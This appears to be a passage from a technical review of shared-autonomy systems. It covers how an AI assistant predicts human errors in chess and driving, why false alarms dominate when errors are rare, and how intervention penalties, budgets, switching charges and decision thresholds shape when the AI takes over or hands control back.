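Two players with the same rating can have different habits, so a model of one person should predict that person's moves better than a model of their rating band. In an early attempt, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) continued Maia's training on a single player's games. According to *Matilda* (2026), this raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points for players with at least 5,000 games, but with about 1,000 games ordinary Maia was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take roughly 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

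Their own method needs only about 20 games. It learns the habits of many frequent players, then works out which of them a new player resembles and adjusts from there. This raised accuracy on new players from 51.5% to 53.2%. With 500 games it reached about 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the first 20. The system could also use the same 20 games to pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, so a personal style can evidently be easy to recognise and still change few predictions.

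It's also unclear whether the gain extends to serious blunders, the moves that matter for a takeover. Twenty games contain about 800 of a player's decisions, but only a modest number of them are serious blunders. Similarly, a car could record thousands of hours of one person's driving and capture hardly any near-crashes.

### Signals from the eyes and face

Outside chess, much of the interest is in signals from the person's body. A camera facing the driver can measure where the driver looks and how long the eyelids stay closed. PERCLOS, a common measure of drowsiness, is the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Such measures estimate the driver's state, and they can be wrong. A driver may stare at the road while thinking about something else, and a quick look at a mirror resembles a distraction until the eyes return to the road.

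The time available affects drivers' decisions, as it does chess players'. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied the reverse case, in which a simulated automated car suggests what to do and the driver decides. When drivers had more than about 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best ones, judged by their own ratings of the gains and losses. In a further experiment, which gave 54 people less time, drivers fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. A model trained only on unhurried driving could therefore mispredict what a driver will do in an emergency.

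Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to predict changes of control from gaze and facial expression. Eight members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, each played a game with Maia as a teammate. On every turn, the player either chose the type of piece and let Maia choose the move, or let Maia choose the type of piece and then chose the move. A webcam recorded the player's eyes and face.

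The researchers collected more than 400 of these choices and analysed 381, after removing opening moves and positions already won or lost. Of the 381, 133 were switches from the previous arrangement. Before a switch, the players' gaze ranged more widely up and down the board (697 pixels against 620) and was less orderly. Switches also tended to come in more critical positions. Facial signs of surprise were slightly stronger before a switch, but the difference was not statistically significant.

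The researchers then trained a model to predict switches second by second and reported an F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real events that set off an alarm.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 has an F1 of 0.64. F1 is closer to the lower of the two values, so a detector can't get a high score by sounding the alarm all the time.

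By that standard, the model picked up a real but weak signal. Its F1 was 0.65, compared with about 0.52 for always predicting a switch. But it was right only 60.5% of the time, while never predicting a switch would be right on about 65% of turns. These comparisons are rough because the researchers scored the model on seconds, not turns. Adding information about the chess position raised the model's accuracy to 64.7% but lowered its F1 to 0.63. The researchers also trained and tested the model on different stretches of the same seven games, after dropping one player with unreliable gaze data, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new person.

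The model predicts when a player wants to change who controls what, not when the player will make an error. Some players let Maia choose the piece when they felt unsure, while others took that choice back because they feared a blunder. Moves after a switch were about 10 centipawns (a tenth of a pawn) worse on average, but the positions were also more critical, so the switch may not have been the cause. A machine that treated the wish to switch as a sign of a coming mistake could take over just when a player wanted more control.

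### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector much better than any of these can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 1% of moments contain an error, and the detector catches 90% of them but raises an alarm in 5% of the other moments. In 10,000 moments there are 100 errors, and the detector catches 90. It raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 moments, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

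The detector is right in about 95% of moments, less than the 99% it would get by never raising an alarm. Its F1 is only 0.26.

Odds make it easier to see what would help:

odds that an alarm is real = odds of an error beforehand × (share of errors caught / false alarm rate)

With the figures above, the odds that an alarm is correct are 1/99 × (90/5), or 18 to 99. Catching every error would raise the odds only to 20 to 99. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise them to 90 to 99.

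| Change | Errors caught | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 15% |
| Catch every error | 100% | 17% |
| Cut the false alarm rate to 1% | 90% | 48% |
| Use a stricter threshold, with 0.5% false alarms | 60% | 55% |
| Watch only situations where 5% of moments contain an error | 90% in those situations | 49% |
| Require a second, independent detector to agree | 81% | 77% |

The stricter threshold is the easiest change to make, but it lets many more errors through. (The 60% is invented, and the real tradeoff depends on the detector.) A second detector helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. For example, adding a second camera helps very little if both cameras mistake sunglasses for closed eyes.

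Estimates of a person's state can help a machine limit its monitoring to risky situations. A drowsiness measure can't identify an error, but it can show when errors are more common, and the same alarm is then more likely to be real. Error rates can also vary a lot within a single task. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) examines 200 games by Go professionals and counts any move that loses more than three points as an error. While the games were still close, the error rate was almost zero in the opening, 5–10% in the middle of the game and nearly 15% late on. With the detector described above, about three in four alarms would be real at a 15% error rate, but almost none would be real in the opening.

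Testing a detector on a set that is half errors, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did, hides how many of its alarms would be false when errors are rare. If their network is right on 71.7% of blunders and 71.7% of other moves, and 10% of moves are blunders, only about 22% of its alarms would be real. A network trained on such a set also gives probabilities that are too high when errors are rarer. If errors occur in 1% of moments, an output of 90% means a chance of only about 8%.

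Frequent checking produces more false alarms. A system that checks a driver every second makes 3,600 checks an hour, so a 5% false alarm rate means about 180 false alarms. They would probably come in clusters, because conditions change little from one second to the next, but drivers still wouldn't tolerate them. Emergency braking largely avoids this problem by waiting until a crash is close and nearly certain, but this gives up most of the time a forecast could have gained. Whether 15% is good enough for a takeover depends on how much harm a needless takeover does compared with a missed error.

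### Where predictions fail systematically

In practice, some people and situations trigger far more false alarms than others, but the calculation so far is based on false alarms being spread randomly across everyone.

A system that predicts errors can mistake skilled but unusual actions for errors. A model trained by imitation gives a low probability to anything few people do, so it may rate a master's queen sacrifice and a beginner's lost queen as equally unlikely. The system needs a separate estimate of the action's value to tell them apart. An estimate learned from ordinary players may still rate the sacrifice as a mistake, because most of them would lose after playing it. A strong engine can evaluate the sacrifice in chess, but there is no equivalent for judging a driver who steers neatly around an obstacle instead of braking.

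Models also predict poorly for people and conditions missing from their training data. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) reports that the weakest and strongest of seven skill groups were the hardest to predict. That study used simple statistics of move sequences, and Otter's accuracy drops only slightly for its strongest players, so the difficulty at that level may be due partly to the method. But the network of Narayanan and colleagues also predicted an advantage for the strongest players that did not appear, which suggests that a better method doesn't remove the difficulty.

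Monroe and colleagues removed moves made under severe time pressure from Maia-3's training data because such moves are noisy. That is reasonable for a model of normal play, but those moves are the most important ones for a takeover system to learn from. Dziwniel and Lu's larger model beat Maia-3 by only 0.4 percentage points under Maia-3's own test rules, but by 4.9 points when players had almost no time left. When Dziwniel and Lu randomly swapped the clock information between positions, the 4.9-point lead shrank by 4.3 points.

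Predictions may also become less reliable once the system is in use, because the training records come from people acting without it, and people may act differently when they know that a machine can step in. In the mode-switching study, some players kept more control for themselves after Maia made choices they disliked, so the same signals could mean something different later in the game.

A takeover also makes it hard to check the prediction that triggered it. If the car brakes before the driver moves, nobody learns whether the driver would have braked. A machine that waits for the person to enter an action has a record of what they chose. A designer could have the system not act on a random share of its alarms and see what people do, but this is much less acceptable on a road than in an online chess game. Running the detector silently before switching it on is safer, but it measures drivers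 who don't yet have the system and may drive differently once they do.

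## The cost of intervening

Even when the AI predicts an error correctly, taking over can have drawbacks for the person. In the braking example, an invented penalty of half a point per takeover was enough to stop the AI from acting at Far. A real designer has to decide what the penalty represents, how large it should be, and whether it applies to every step the AI controls or only when control switches between the person and the AI.

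### What the charge stands for

The most immediate harm is disruption. A chess player who has planned three moves ahead has to plan again if the AI plays something else, perhaps with little time left on the clock. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every change of control, in either direction, adds to the person's mental load. A fixed penalty per takeover approximates this harm reasonably well, although it will be too low for a player with a plan and too high for one without.

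Transition risk is the chance that the person makes a mistake just after getting control back, because they have lost track of the situation. This chance depends on where the hand-back happens. If 2% of hand-backs lead to a crash that loses 100 points, each takeover loses 2 points on average. But the chance of a crash might be 10% in a bend and 0.1% on an empty straight road, so an AI that used the 2-point average everywhere would take over too readily before a bend. If the human value function allows for people's confusion after a hand-back, the value gap already includes this loss, and designers who add it separately count it twice. Functions learned from people acting without takeovers, like the one in the chess study, leave it out.

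A fixed penalty for each takeover doesn't account for how often takeovers happen or whether they were needed. Ten takeovers in an hour may bother a driver far more than ten times as much as one, and a needless takeover presumably bothers them more than one that prevented a crash.

How much people mind losing control depends on what they are doing. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday and work activities people would hand to AI, finds that some activities have "experiential value", meaning that people get something out of taking part, apart from the result. Someone may want to play their own chess but be glad to have a machine do their tax return. A single number could represent what one person loses when AI takes over one activity, provided that person can quantify the loss at all.

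Lost practice is the hardest effect of intervening to include in the AI's reward, because it shows up after the episode has ended, while the reward usually covers a single game or landing. *AI Assistants Overassist*, which tests language models as tutors of simulated students, is motivated by the concern that stepping in too early or too often may hinder learning. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, point out that an influential older approach to helpful software weighs only the immediate benefits and drawbacks of each action. Their model can include delayed effects, but somebody still has to decide how many points of today's score a future improvement is worth. That value also differs between people. An expert loses almost nothing by missing one more routine move, and a beginner might even learn from watching a good one.

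One number can therefore control how often an AI steps in, but it can't tell the AI which takeovers will cost the person most.

### A price for each step

The simplest way to include a cost is to subtract it from the reward. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Weihao Tan and colleagues use

reward to the AI = task reward − λ × I

where I is 1 on any step where the AI's action differs from the person's, and 0 on every other step. The fixed penalty λ has nothing to do with the λ that mixes two inputs in shared control. The AI sees the person's action before choosing its own, so it pays nothing when the two agree. It pays the same amount whether its action differs a little or a lot.

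If each takeover carries a penalty of λ, taking over is worthwhile only when it improves the expected result by more than λ. The thresholds in the chess simulations of Narayanan and colleagues have the same effect. An AI that steps in only when it expects to raise the chance of winning by at least 5 percentage points behaves as if each takeover carried a penalty of 5 points.

In a small example by Tan and colleagues, λ changes the kind of help as well as the amount. A simulated person follows a flawed route across a grid toward a target worth 10 points, and loses 10 points for stepping into water. When λ is high (the highest value was 3), the AI intervenes only when the person is about to enter the water. As λ falls toward zero, the AI also corrects more and more of the route.

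Choosing λ requires a good understanding of the reward. If designers multiply every reward by ten, they must also multiply λ by ten to keep its effect the same. Despite this drawback, *UniIntervene* (2026) applies a per-step penalty in the reverse case, where a person steps in for a robot that is learning a task.

### A limit on the number of steps

A user may find it easier to limit the number of interventions than to set a penalty for each one. Tan and colleagues tried a hard budget, which allows the AI a set number of interventions per episode. Each step on which the AI replaces the person's action uses up one. When none are left, the person's action always goes through. The AI can see how many interventions remain, so it can learn to save some for later.

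Narayanan and colleagues instead limit the expected share of steps:

(1/T) × expected total of φ over the episode ≤ B

T is the number of steps, φ is the probability that the AI takes over in a given state, and B is the largest average share of steps the AI may control. If B is 10%, the AI could control half the steps in one game and none in the next four, provided all five games are equally long.

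The two papers also count differently. Narayanan and colleagues count every step on which the AI acts, even if the person would have done the same thing. For the driver at Near, who brakes unaided four times out of five, every takeover would use up some of the allowance. An AI that waited to see the driver's action, as in the version by Tan and colleagues, would use it only one time in five. (On a real road, of course, waiting takes time.)

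Tan and colleagues also have a version with a limit on the expected number of interventions:

maximise the expected total task reward, subject to expected number of interventions ≤ c

To solve it, they turn the limit back into a penalty that changes during training. After each step, the algorithm updates λ:

λ ← λ − α(c′ − I)

Here c′ is the share of steps on which the AI is allowed to intervene, which is c divided by the number of steps, and α is a small number that sets how fast λ changes. Suppose c′ is 0.1 and α is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.009 after a step with an intervention and falls by 0.001 after a step without one. These changes cancel out when the AI intervenes on one step in ten.

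λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts here as a penalty on each intervention. It rises while the AI intervenes more often than the limit allows and falls while the AI intervenes less often. If λ settles, its value is roughly the extra reward the AI could earn with one more intervention.

Tan and colleagues argue against discounting (counting later rewards for less) because it would reduce the penalty for intervening late in an episode. But they list a discount factor of 0.99 for their main experiment. With that factor, a penalty 100 steps away counts for just over a third as much as an immediate one.

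For a fixed task, a penalty for each takeover and a limit on the expected number of takeovers can lead to the same behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose a takeover would gain more than the penalty, λ, at 5 moments in a drive on a dry day and at 50 on an icy day. With a fixed penalty, the AI takes over 5 times on the dry day and 50 times on the icy one. With a limit of 5, it skips 45 worthwhile takeovers on the icy day. If λ correctly measures the burden each takeover places on the driver, the fixed penalty gives the best result on both days. A limit makes more sense if the driver would switch the system off after a certain number of takeovers, however useful they were.

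A designer can instead fix the performance that person and AI must reach together and then minimise the number of interventions. According to Tan and colleagues, a 2020 method by Schaff and Walter does this. The approach suits a task with a clear safety standard, but the designer has to know beforehand what standard is achievable.

### Four simulated pilots

Tan and colleagues compared these methods in Lunar Lander, a simple computer game in which a pilot fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a marked spot. This was early work, and no people took part. Four programs stood in for human pilots:

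- The "noop" pilot did nothing.
- The "sensor" pilot only fired the left or right engine to move toward the landing spot.
- The noisy pilot flew as well as the best program the researchers had, except for a 25% chance of a random action at each step.
- The laggy pilot was the same good program with an 80% chance of repeating its previous action.

For each pilot and each setting, the researchers trained ten copilots and tested each on 100 flights. They also tested a 2018 copilot by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which accepts the pilot's action unless the action's estimated value is too far below that of the best available action.

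Under the fixed penalty, the copilot needed the fewest interventions to reach the highest reward in almost every case. In a test on the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, again with a simulated player, a copilot with this penalty came close to the best possible score while intervening on 21% of steps. The interventions also came at sensible moments. With λ set to 2, the copilot helping the sensor pilot intervened more when the craft was falling fast or tilting steeply.

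The hard budget did about as well as the 2018 copilot for three of the pilots but failed badly with the laggy one. The laggy pilot took many more steps to finish a flight, so the same number of interventions covered a smaller part of it. A budget of 100 covers half of a 200-step flight but only a tenth of a 1,000-step flight, the longest the game allowed. This could be a serious flaw with real people, who may be slow because they are struggling. Limiting the share of steps with interventions, rather than the number, would avoid it.

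The adaptive method had the opposite problem. It intervened often and scored well almost regardless of the limit, even when the limit was zero. With a limit of zero, λ rises after every intervention and never falls, so in theory the penalty should outweigh any gain after enough training. Training probably ended before λ had risen far enough. Tan and colleagues present the limit as a way for users to tell the system that they don't want to lose control more than, say, 10% of the time. They also acknowledge that the method can't serve users who want very few interventions, and those users are the most likely to care about the limit.

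The experiment measured how much reward each method earned for a given number of interventions. Tan and colleagues treat the number of interventions as a reasonable stand-in for the user's experience, but the pilots were simulated, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would be happier with fewer interventions.

### Charging for the switch

A penalty per step makes a long takeover expensive even if the person barely notices it after the first moment. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use separate charges for being in control and for changing control:

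total cost = sum over all steps of (cost on the road + cost of whoever is in control + cost of switching, if control has just changed)

The model divides each step into two layers. In the first, a switching policy gives control to the person or the machine, based on the situation and who was last in control. Whoever has control then chooses an action, and in the second layer that action changes the situation. This lets the algorithm learn how a particular driver behaves separately from how traffic behaves, and reuse what it has learned about traffic for a new driver.

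The researchers tested this in a simulation of a car moving forward along a three-lane road for ten steps at a time. The car lost 2 points for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had learned to drive on roads without other cars and was nearly perfect there. The simulated human misjudged the penalty in each lane at random but was generally more reliable in heavy traffic. After training, the algorithm let the machine drive in light traffic and switched to the human when traffic got heavier. When there was no penalty for switching or for human control, it gave the human control more often in heavy traffic. With ten different simulated drivers, the algorithm reused what it had learned about traffic and so lost far fewer points while learning than a standard algorithm did.

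In this simulation, human control carried a penalty and machine control did not, because the penalty represented the driver's workload. An AI meant to leave people in control needs the penalty on machine control instead. The model also assumes that people drive the same way after a switch as before it, so it can account for transition risk only as part of the fixed penalty for switching. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often false.

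Whether a takeover is worthwhile can depend on whether the AI is penalized per step or per switch. Suppose one AI takes over once for ten steps and improves the result by 0.3 points per step, while another takes over ten separate times, for one step each, and gains 0.5 points each time. With a penalty of 0.4 points per step, the first AI has a net loss of 1 point and the second a net gain of 1 point. With a penalty of 2 points per takeover, which covers both taking control and giving it back, the first has a net gain of 1 point and the second a net loss of 15 points.

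| | Gain before costs | Net gain with the penalty per step | Net gain with the switching charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One takeover of ten steps | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Ten takeovers of one step | 5 | +1 | −15 |

With these numbers, the two charges are equal for a takeover of five steps. The switching charge is larger than the per-step charge for shorter takeovers and smaller for longer ones. A switching charge better suits disruption and transition risk, which come mostly from the change of control. A per-step charge better suits the person's loss of control and practice, which grows with the time the machine is in control.

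A switching charge on its own also gives the AI a reason to keep control. If it expects two errors with a few safe steps in between, two takeovers incur a charge of 4 points, while one long takeover incurs only 2. Adding a charge of 0.4 for every step of machine control limits this, because keeping control for more than five safe steps then adds more points than a second takeover. A system can also limit both the number and the length of takeovers. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, describes a system in which a large AI model could take over from a robot's own learned controller at most three times per episode, for at most 900 actions each time. No person was in control there, but the same two limits would work for takeovers from people.

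### Waiting until an intervention pays

A higher cost also changes when an AI should step in. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks such as physical therapy, in which the effort comes long before the benefit. The AI can briefly make the effort feel lighter or the future feel more important, but it does not take over, and the person still decides whether to exercise.

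Nofshin and colleagues model a person who moves along a chain of states toward a goal and may give up on the way. They prove that the AI's best plan divides the chain into at most three stretches. Far from the goal, the AI does nothing, because no intervention would get the person to act or because reaching the goal would take too many interventions to be worth it. Close to the goal, the person carries on without help. Intervening is worthwhile only in the stretch between these two, and a higher cost of intervening can make that stretch start later.

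Suppose a patient needs ten exercise sessions and will finish alone after the eighth. Success is worth 10 points, and until then each session takes one prompt. If a prompt costs 1.5 points, the AI should start helping a patient who has completed two sessions, since six prompts cost 9 points. It should not help one who has completed only one, since seven would cost 10.5. If a prompt costs 3 points, the patient must already have completed five sessions. The patients with the furthest to go get no help. (This leaves out the chance that a patient gives up or loses ground, which the full model includes.)

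The window also depends on the person. Nofshin and colleagues describe two simulated patients who both care very little about the future. The AI intervenes in the first four states of the chain for the patient who finds exercise only mildly unpleasant, but only in the last state before the goal for the one who finds it very unpleasant.

No people took part in this study either, and its exact result doesn't apply to takeovers, because an AI that can act in the person's place doesn't have to persuade them. But cost can delay a takeover too, as the half-point charge did at Far, where an AI that waits usually avoids it. Waiting is more dangerous on a road than in physical therapy, because it can leave too little room to brake.

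### Should a correct takeover cost anything?

McMahan and colleagues argue that a designer should penalise only unnecessary interventions, because intervening is not bad in itself. They apply no intervention penalty to their own copilot, which compares the value of its action with the value of the person's.

They compared it with the penalty method in Lunar Lander, using the same type of neural network for both copilots. A noisy simulated pilot landed successfully on 21% of flights without help, 58% with the penalty copilot and 83% with theirs. For a laggy pilot, the figures were 61%, 76% and 96%. Their copilot also led to fewer crashes.

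This is good evidence that a penalty can suppress useful help, but weaker evidence that takeovers should carry no penalty, because the landing rate doesn't include any downside for the pilot. If there is one, a copilot that ignores it has an advantage in this comparison. A lower λ would also let the penalty copilot step in more often, which might narrow the gap.

Penalising only needless takeovers is also hard. The penalty would change nothing for an AI that judged every action correctly, because it would have no reason to make a needless takeover. If the AI misjudges actions, it can't tell at the time which of its takeovers are needless. In a simulator, a designer could find out afterwards by replaying the same moment with the person's own action, and train the AI on the result, but this is rarely possible outside a simulator. Penalising every takeover gives some protection against such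 mistakes, because the AI then takes over only when the estimated gain is large enough to leave room for error. This penalty can therefore be useful even if takeovers do the person no harm.

The usual reply to McMahan and colleagues is that even correct takeovers have a downside for the person. If the AI replaces a player's blunder with a better move, the player may win and still feel that the win isn't theirs.

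Some experimental evidence supports this. Lübbecke and Schnedler, in *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, found that 20% of their subjects rejected help they didn't need and insisted on their own solution, although this cost them something and didn't change the result. These subjects cared about more than the outcome. But McMahan and colleagues could agree that the help deserved a penalty, since it was unnecessary.

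In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), people did a simple task with gains and losses in which they could make their own choices or delegate them. Some gave up money to keep control, and overconfidence did not explain this. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports a similar result with an AI and a human as possible delegates. People delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which suggests that a general wish to decide for themselves mattered more than distrust of machines.

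McMahan and colleagues asked eight people who played Lunar Lander how much they thought their inputs had affected the flight. The ratings were about the same with the copilot as without it, and higher than with an older copilot that was active at every step. Well-chosen takeovers may therefore do little to reduce people's sense of control. However, the players landed far more often with the copilot's help, which may have influenced their ratings. They also weren't told which system they were using, and at 50 frames a second a very short takeover could easily pass unnoticed, whereas a driver will notice a car braking hard.

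### Measuring the cost in people

λ is an exchange rate between takeovers and reward, so measuring it means finding out how much reward people would give up to avoid a takeover. Suppose a player makes 20 flights and earns money for each landing. If they are indifferent between 12 landings with no takeovers and 14 landings with 40 takeovers, then 40 takeovers cost them as much as 2 landings, and λ is 0.05 landings per takeover. If they would accept 80 takeovers only in return for 18 landings, the cost rises to 0.075 each, and a constant λ is the wrong model for this player.

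Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, like those McMahan and colleagues collected, can't provide this number unless they are converted into reward. The delegation experiments come closer because people gave up money. But in the study by Lübbecke and Schnedler, a fifth of the subjects paid to refuse help and the rest did not, so a λ set at the average would be too high for most of them and too low for the others.

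Economists disagree about why people pay to keep control. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, measured the wish for freedom, the wish for power and the dislike of interference separately, and found that dislike of interference explained people's behaviour best. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) found in France and Japan that people valued control for its own sake, but that the only significant motive was self-reliance. Someone who dislikes interference from other people may mind a machine taking over much less, but someone who wants to rely on themselves loses that whether a person or a machine takes over, even when the takeover is correct.

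In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who wanted more automation were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI service at all, but how much they would pay depended more consistently on the savings and extra expenses they expected. If the same holds for takeovers, asking people for a price may reveal more about their finances than about how much they value being in control.

All these experiments asked people whether to accept help or whom to let decide. None had a machine replace people's actions mid-task without asking, and a loss of control that people have agreed to may feel quite different from one that surprises them. A direct test would vary both the pay and the number of takeovers, and would include correct and needless takeovers to see whether people would give up as much pay to avoid one kind as the other. Tan and colleagues tried thirteen values of λ in Lunar Lander,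 from 0 to 50, but they used only simulated pilots, so they could not find out which value a person would have chosen.

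## When to take control and when to give it back

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a takeover if the error would be bad enough. Let p be the probability that the person is about to make an error, given everything the machine has observed. If the person was about to err, the takeover improves the result by G. If the person would have done well, it worsens the result by H. Either way there is a fixed cost, c. The expected benefit is

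pG − (1 − p)H − c

which is positive when

p > (H + c) / (G + H)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With G = 10, H = 2 and c = 1, it is 3/12, or 25%. If G rises to 100 because the error could injure someone, the break-even probability falls to 3/102, or about 3%.

In the calculation about rare errors, the alarm was correct about 15% of the time, which is between these two thresholds. When G is 10, 100 such alarms lead to 15 useful takeovers that gain 150 points and 85 needless ones that lose 170. Subtracting fixed costs of 100 leaves a net loss of 120 points. When G is 100, the same 100 alarms produce a net gain of 1,230 points.

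The threshold also determines how many needless takeovers a designer accepts for each useful one, given that a useful takeover gains G − c and a needless one loses H + c. A designer who picks 25% accepts three, and one who picks 3% accepts about 32. If annoyance builds up with repetition, H grows with use and the threshold should rise with it.

The value gap is another form of the same calculation. At Near, the driver fails to brake with probability 0.2, and in that case the AI saves 95 points by braking. If the driver would have braked anyway, the AI's braking changes nothing, so H is zero. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 95, or 19, which is the value gap at Near. An AI that can estimate values can thus take over whenever the gap exceeds c, even in a task with many possible errors of different sizes.

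### Acting, warning or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derived a threshold for when to act in LookOut, a program that read a user's Microsoft Outlook email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Acting and not acting each had one value if the user wanted the service and another if the user didn't. The threshold is the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected value.

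Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle range. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two thresholds, and acted above the higher one.

For takeovers, a warning can serve the same purpose as the question. Suppose a warning prevents six out of ten errors, but the annoyance subtracts half a point for everyone who receives it. With G = 10, the warning's expected benefit is 6p − 0.5, compared with 12p − 3 for a takeover.

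| Chance of an error | Do nothing | Warn | Take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| 15% | 0 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 30% | 0 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | +2.5 | +3.0 |

Warning is best when the probability of an error is between about 8% and 42%, so an alarm that is right 15% of the time justifies a warning here. The option of warning also raises the threshold for an immediate takeover from 25% to 42%, because a takeover has to be better than both warning and doing nothing. When G is 100, the machine should take over if the probability is above about 6%.

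The thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds themselves. The program's probability estimates would be too high for anyone who gets few messages about meetings, because Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The program kept learning from each user's own email, which could correct this.

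*From Proposal to Execution* (2026) applies a similar set of options to robotics, with a separate option for the human to evaluate a proposal before it takes effect.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probabilities to argue that machines sometimes need to take control without asking. In their braking case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver does nothing. The computer has to recognise the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking, and it can get either judgement wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, then

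chance that a warning prevents the crash = P(recognises danger) × P(notices no braking) × P(driver responds)

chance that automatic braking prevents it = P(recognises danger) × P(notices no braking)

With hypothetical values of 95%, 99% and 70%, the warning works 66% of the time and the braking 94%. Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response.

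The comparison leaves out the harm done by false alarms. Both systems respond to a safe situation equally often, but a needless warning irritates the driver, while needless braking may cause the car behind to hit this one. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this difference but don't quantify it. Their equations show that acting prevents at least as many crashes as warning, but to show that acting is better overall, a designer also needs G, H and the frequency of real danger.

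H also depends on what kind of action the machine replaces. In a second case, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car, and the computer keeps the car in its lane. The computer has to infer the driver's intention early, for example from more frequent glances at the mirror, so it will sometimes be wrong. The driver may not notice if it blocks a lane change they never meant to make, but will certainly notice if it blocks a safe one they wanted to make.

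Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator where the computer made no mistakes. Drivers accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept having their steering blocked, although blocking prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people are readier to let a machine do what they have failed to do than to let it stop them doing what they want. If so, using the same threshold for both kinds of takeover would be a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan favour a softer form of blocking, in which the steering wheel stiffens but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder.

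### A tolerance for imperfect actions

In fast tasks such as flying, nobody can write down G and H for every situation, but reinforcement learning can estimate the value of each action. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a copilot that accepts the pilot's action if it is good enough. An action passes if

Q′(action) ≥ (1 − α) × Q′(best action)

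where Q′ is the amount by which the action's Q exceeds that of the worst action available. The tolerance, α, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the best action passes, and at 1 everything does.

When the pilot's action fails the test, the copilot carries out the acceptable action closest to it, which need not be the best one. Suppose α is 0.3 and the best action, firing no engine, has a Q′ of 10, so any action with a Q′ of at least 7 passes. If the pilot chooses full thrust, which has a Q′ of 6, and half thrust has a Q′ of 8, the copilot uses half thrust. Reddy and colleagues chose this design because people steer by watching what their inputs do. If the craft consistently does something unrelated to the pilot's commands, the commands get worse.

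The copilot treats the pilot's input as another sensor reading and learns from reward what that input implies about the pilot's intention. In one experiment, pilots had to land a small drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object. Reddy and colleagues explain on their page about the work that the pilot saw only the view from the drone, which made it easy to aim the camera but hard to find the pad. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had in mind. Neither had all the information needed to finish alone, so the copilot could not take over completely. The copilot helped the four people who flew the drone. Twelve others played Lunar Lander, and they succeeded much more often and had fewer catastrophic failures with its help.

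Unlike a break-even rule, the tolerance scales with the difference in value between the best and worst actions at that moment. With α at 0.3, the copilot allows a loss of 29 points when that difference is 100, but corrects a loss of 0.4 when it is only 1. A fixed cost of one point per takeover would reverse both decisions, which is presumably much closer to what people want from a system that takes over only for serious errors.

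### Better for every possible goal

The interventional assistance of McMahan and colleagues has no tolerance to tune. The copilot doesn't know the pilot's goal, so it compares its own action with the pilot's under every goal the pilot might have:

A = average over all goals g of sign[Q(copilot's action, g) − Q(pilot's action, g)]

For each goal, the sign is +1 when the copilot's action is better than the person's and −1 when it is worse. The copilot takes over only when A equals 1, which means its action is better for every goal. The Q values come from an expert program trained to solve the task.

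With nine possible landing sites, a copilot whose action is better for eight and worse for one gets A = 7/9 and does not take over. This protects a pilot who is heading for the ninth site. But the rule uses only the sign of each difference and ignores its size. The copilot would take over to gain a hundredth of a point at all nine sites, but not to save 50 points at eight sites if it would lose one point at the ninth.

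The copilot produces its alternative by adding a little random noise to the pilot's action, then removing noise as it learned to do from 10 million examples of expert play. This pulls the action toward something an expert might do. Comparing the two actions over 1,000 possible goals took about 3 milliseconds, and a game running at 50 frames a second allows 20 milliseconds per frame.

### The guarantee and its gap

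McMahan and colleagues offer a guarantee that the combined system does at least as well as the pilot alone when the pilot is near-perfect, and at least as well as the copilot alone when the pilot is very bad.

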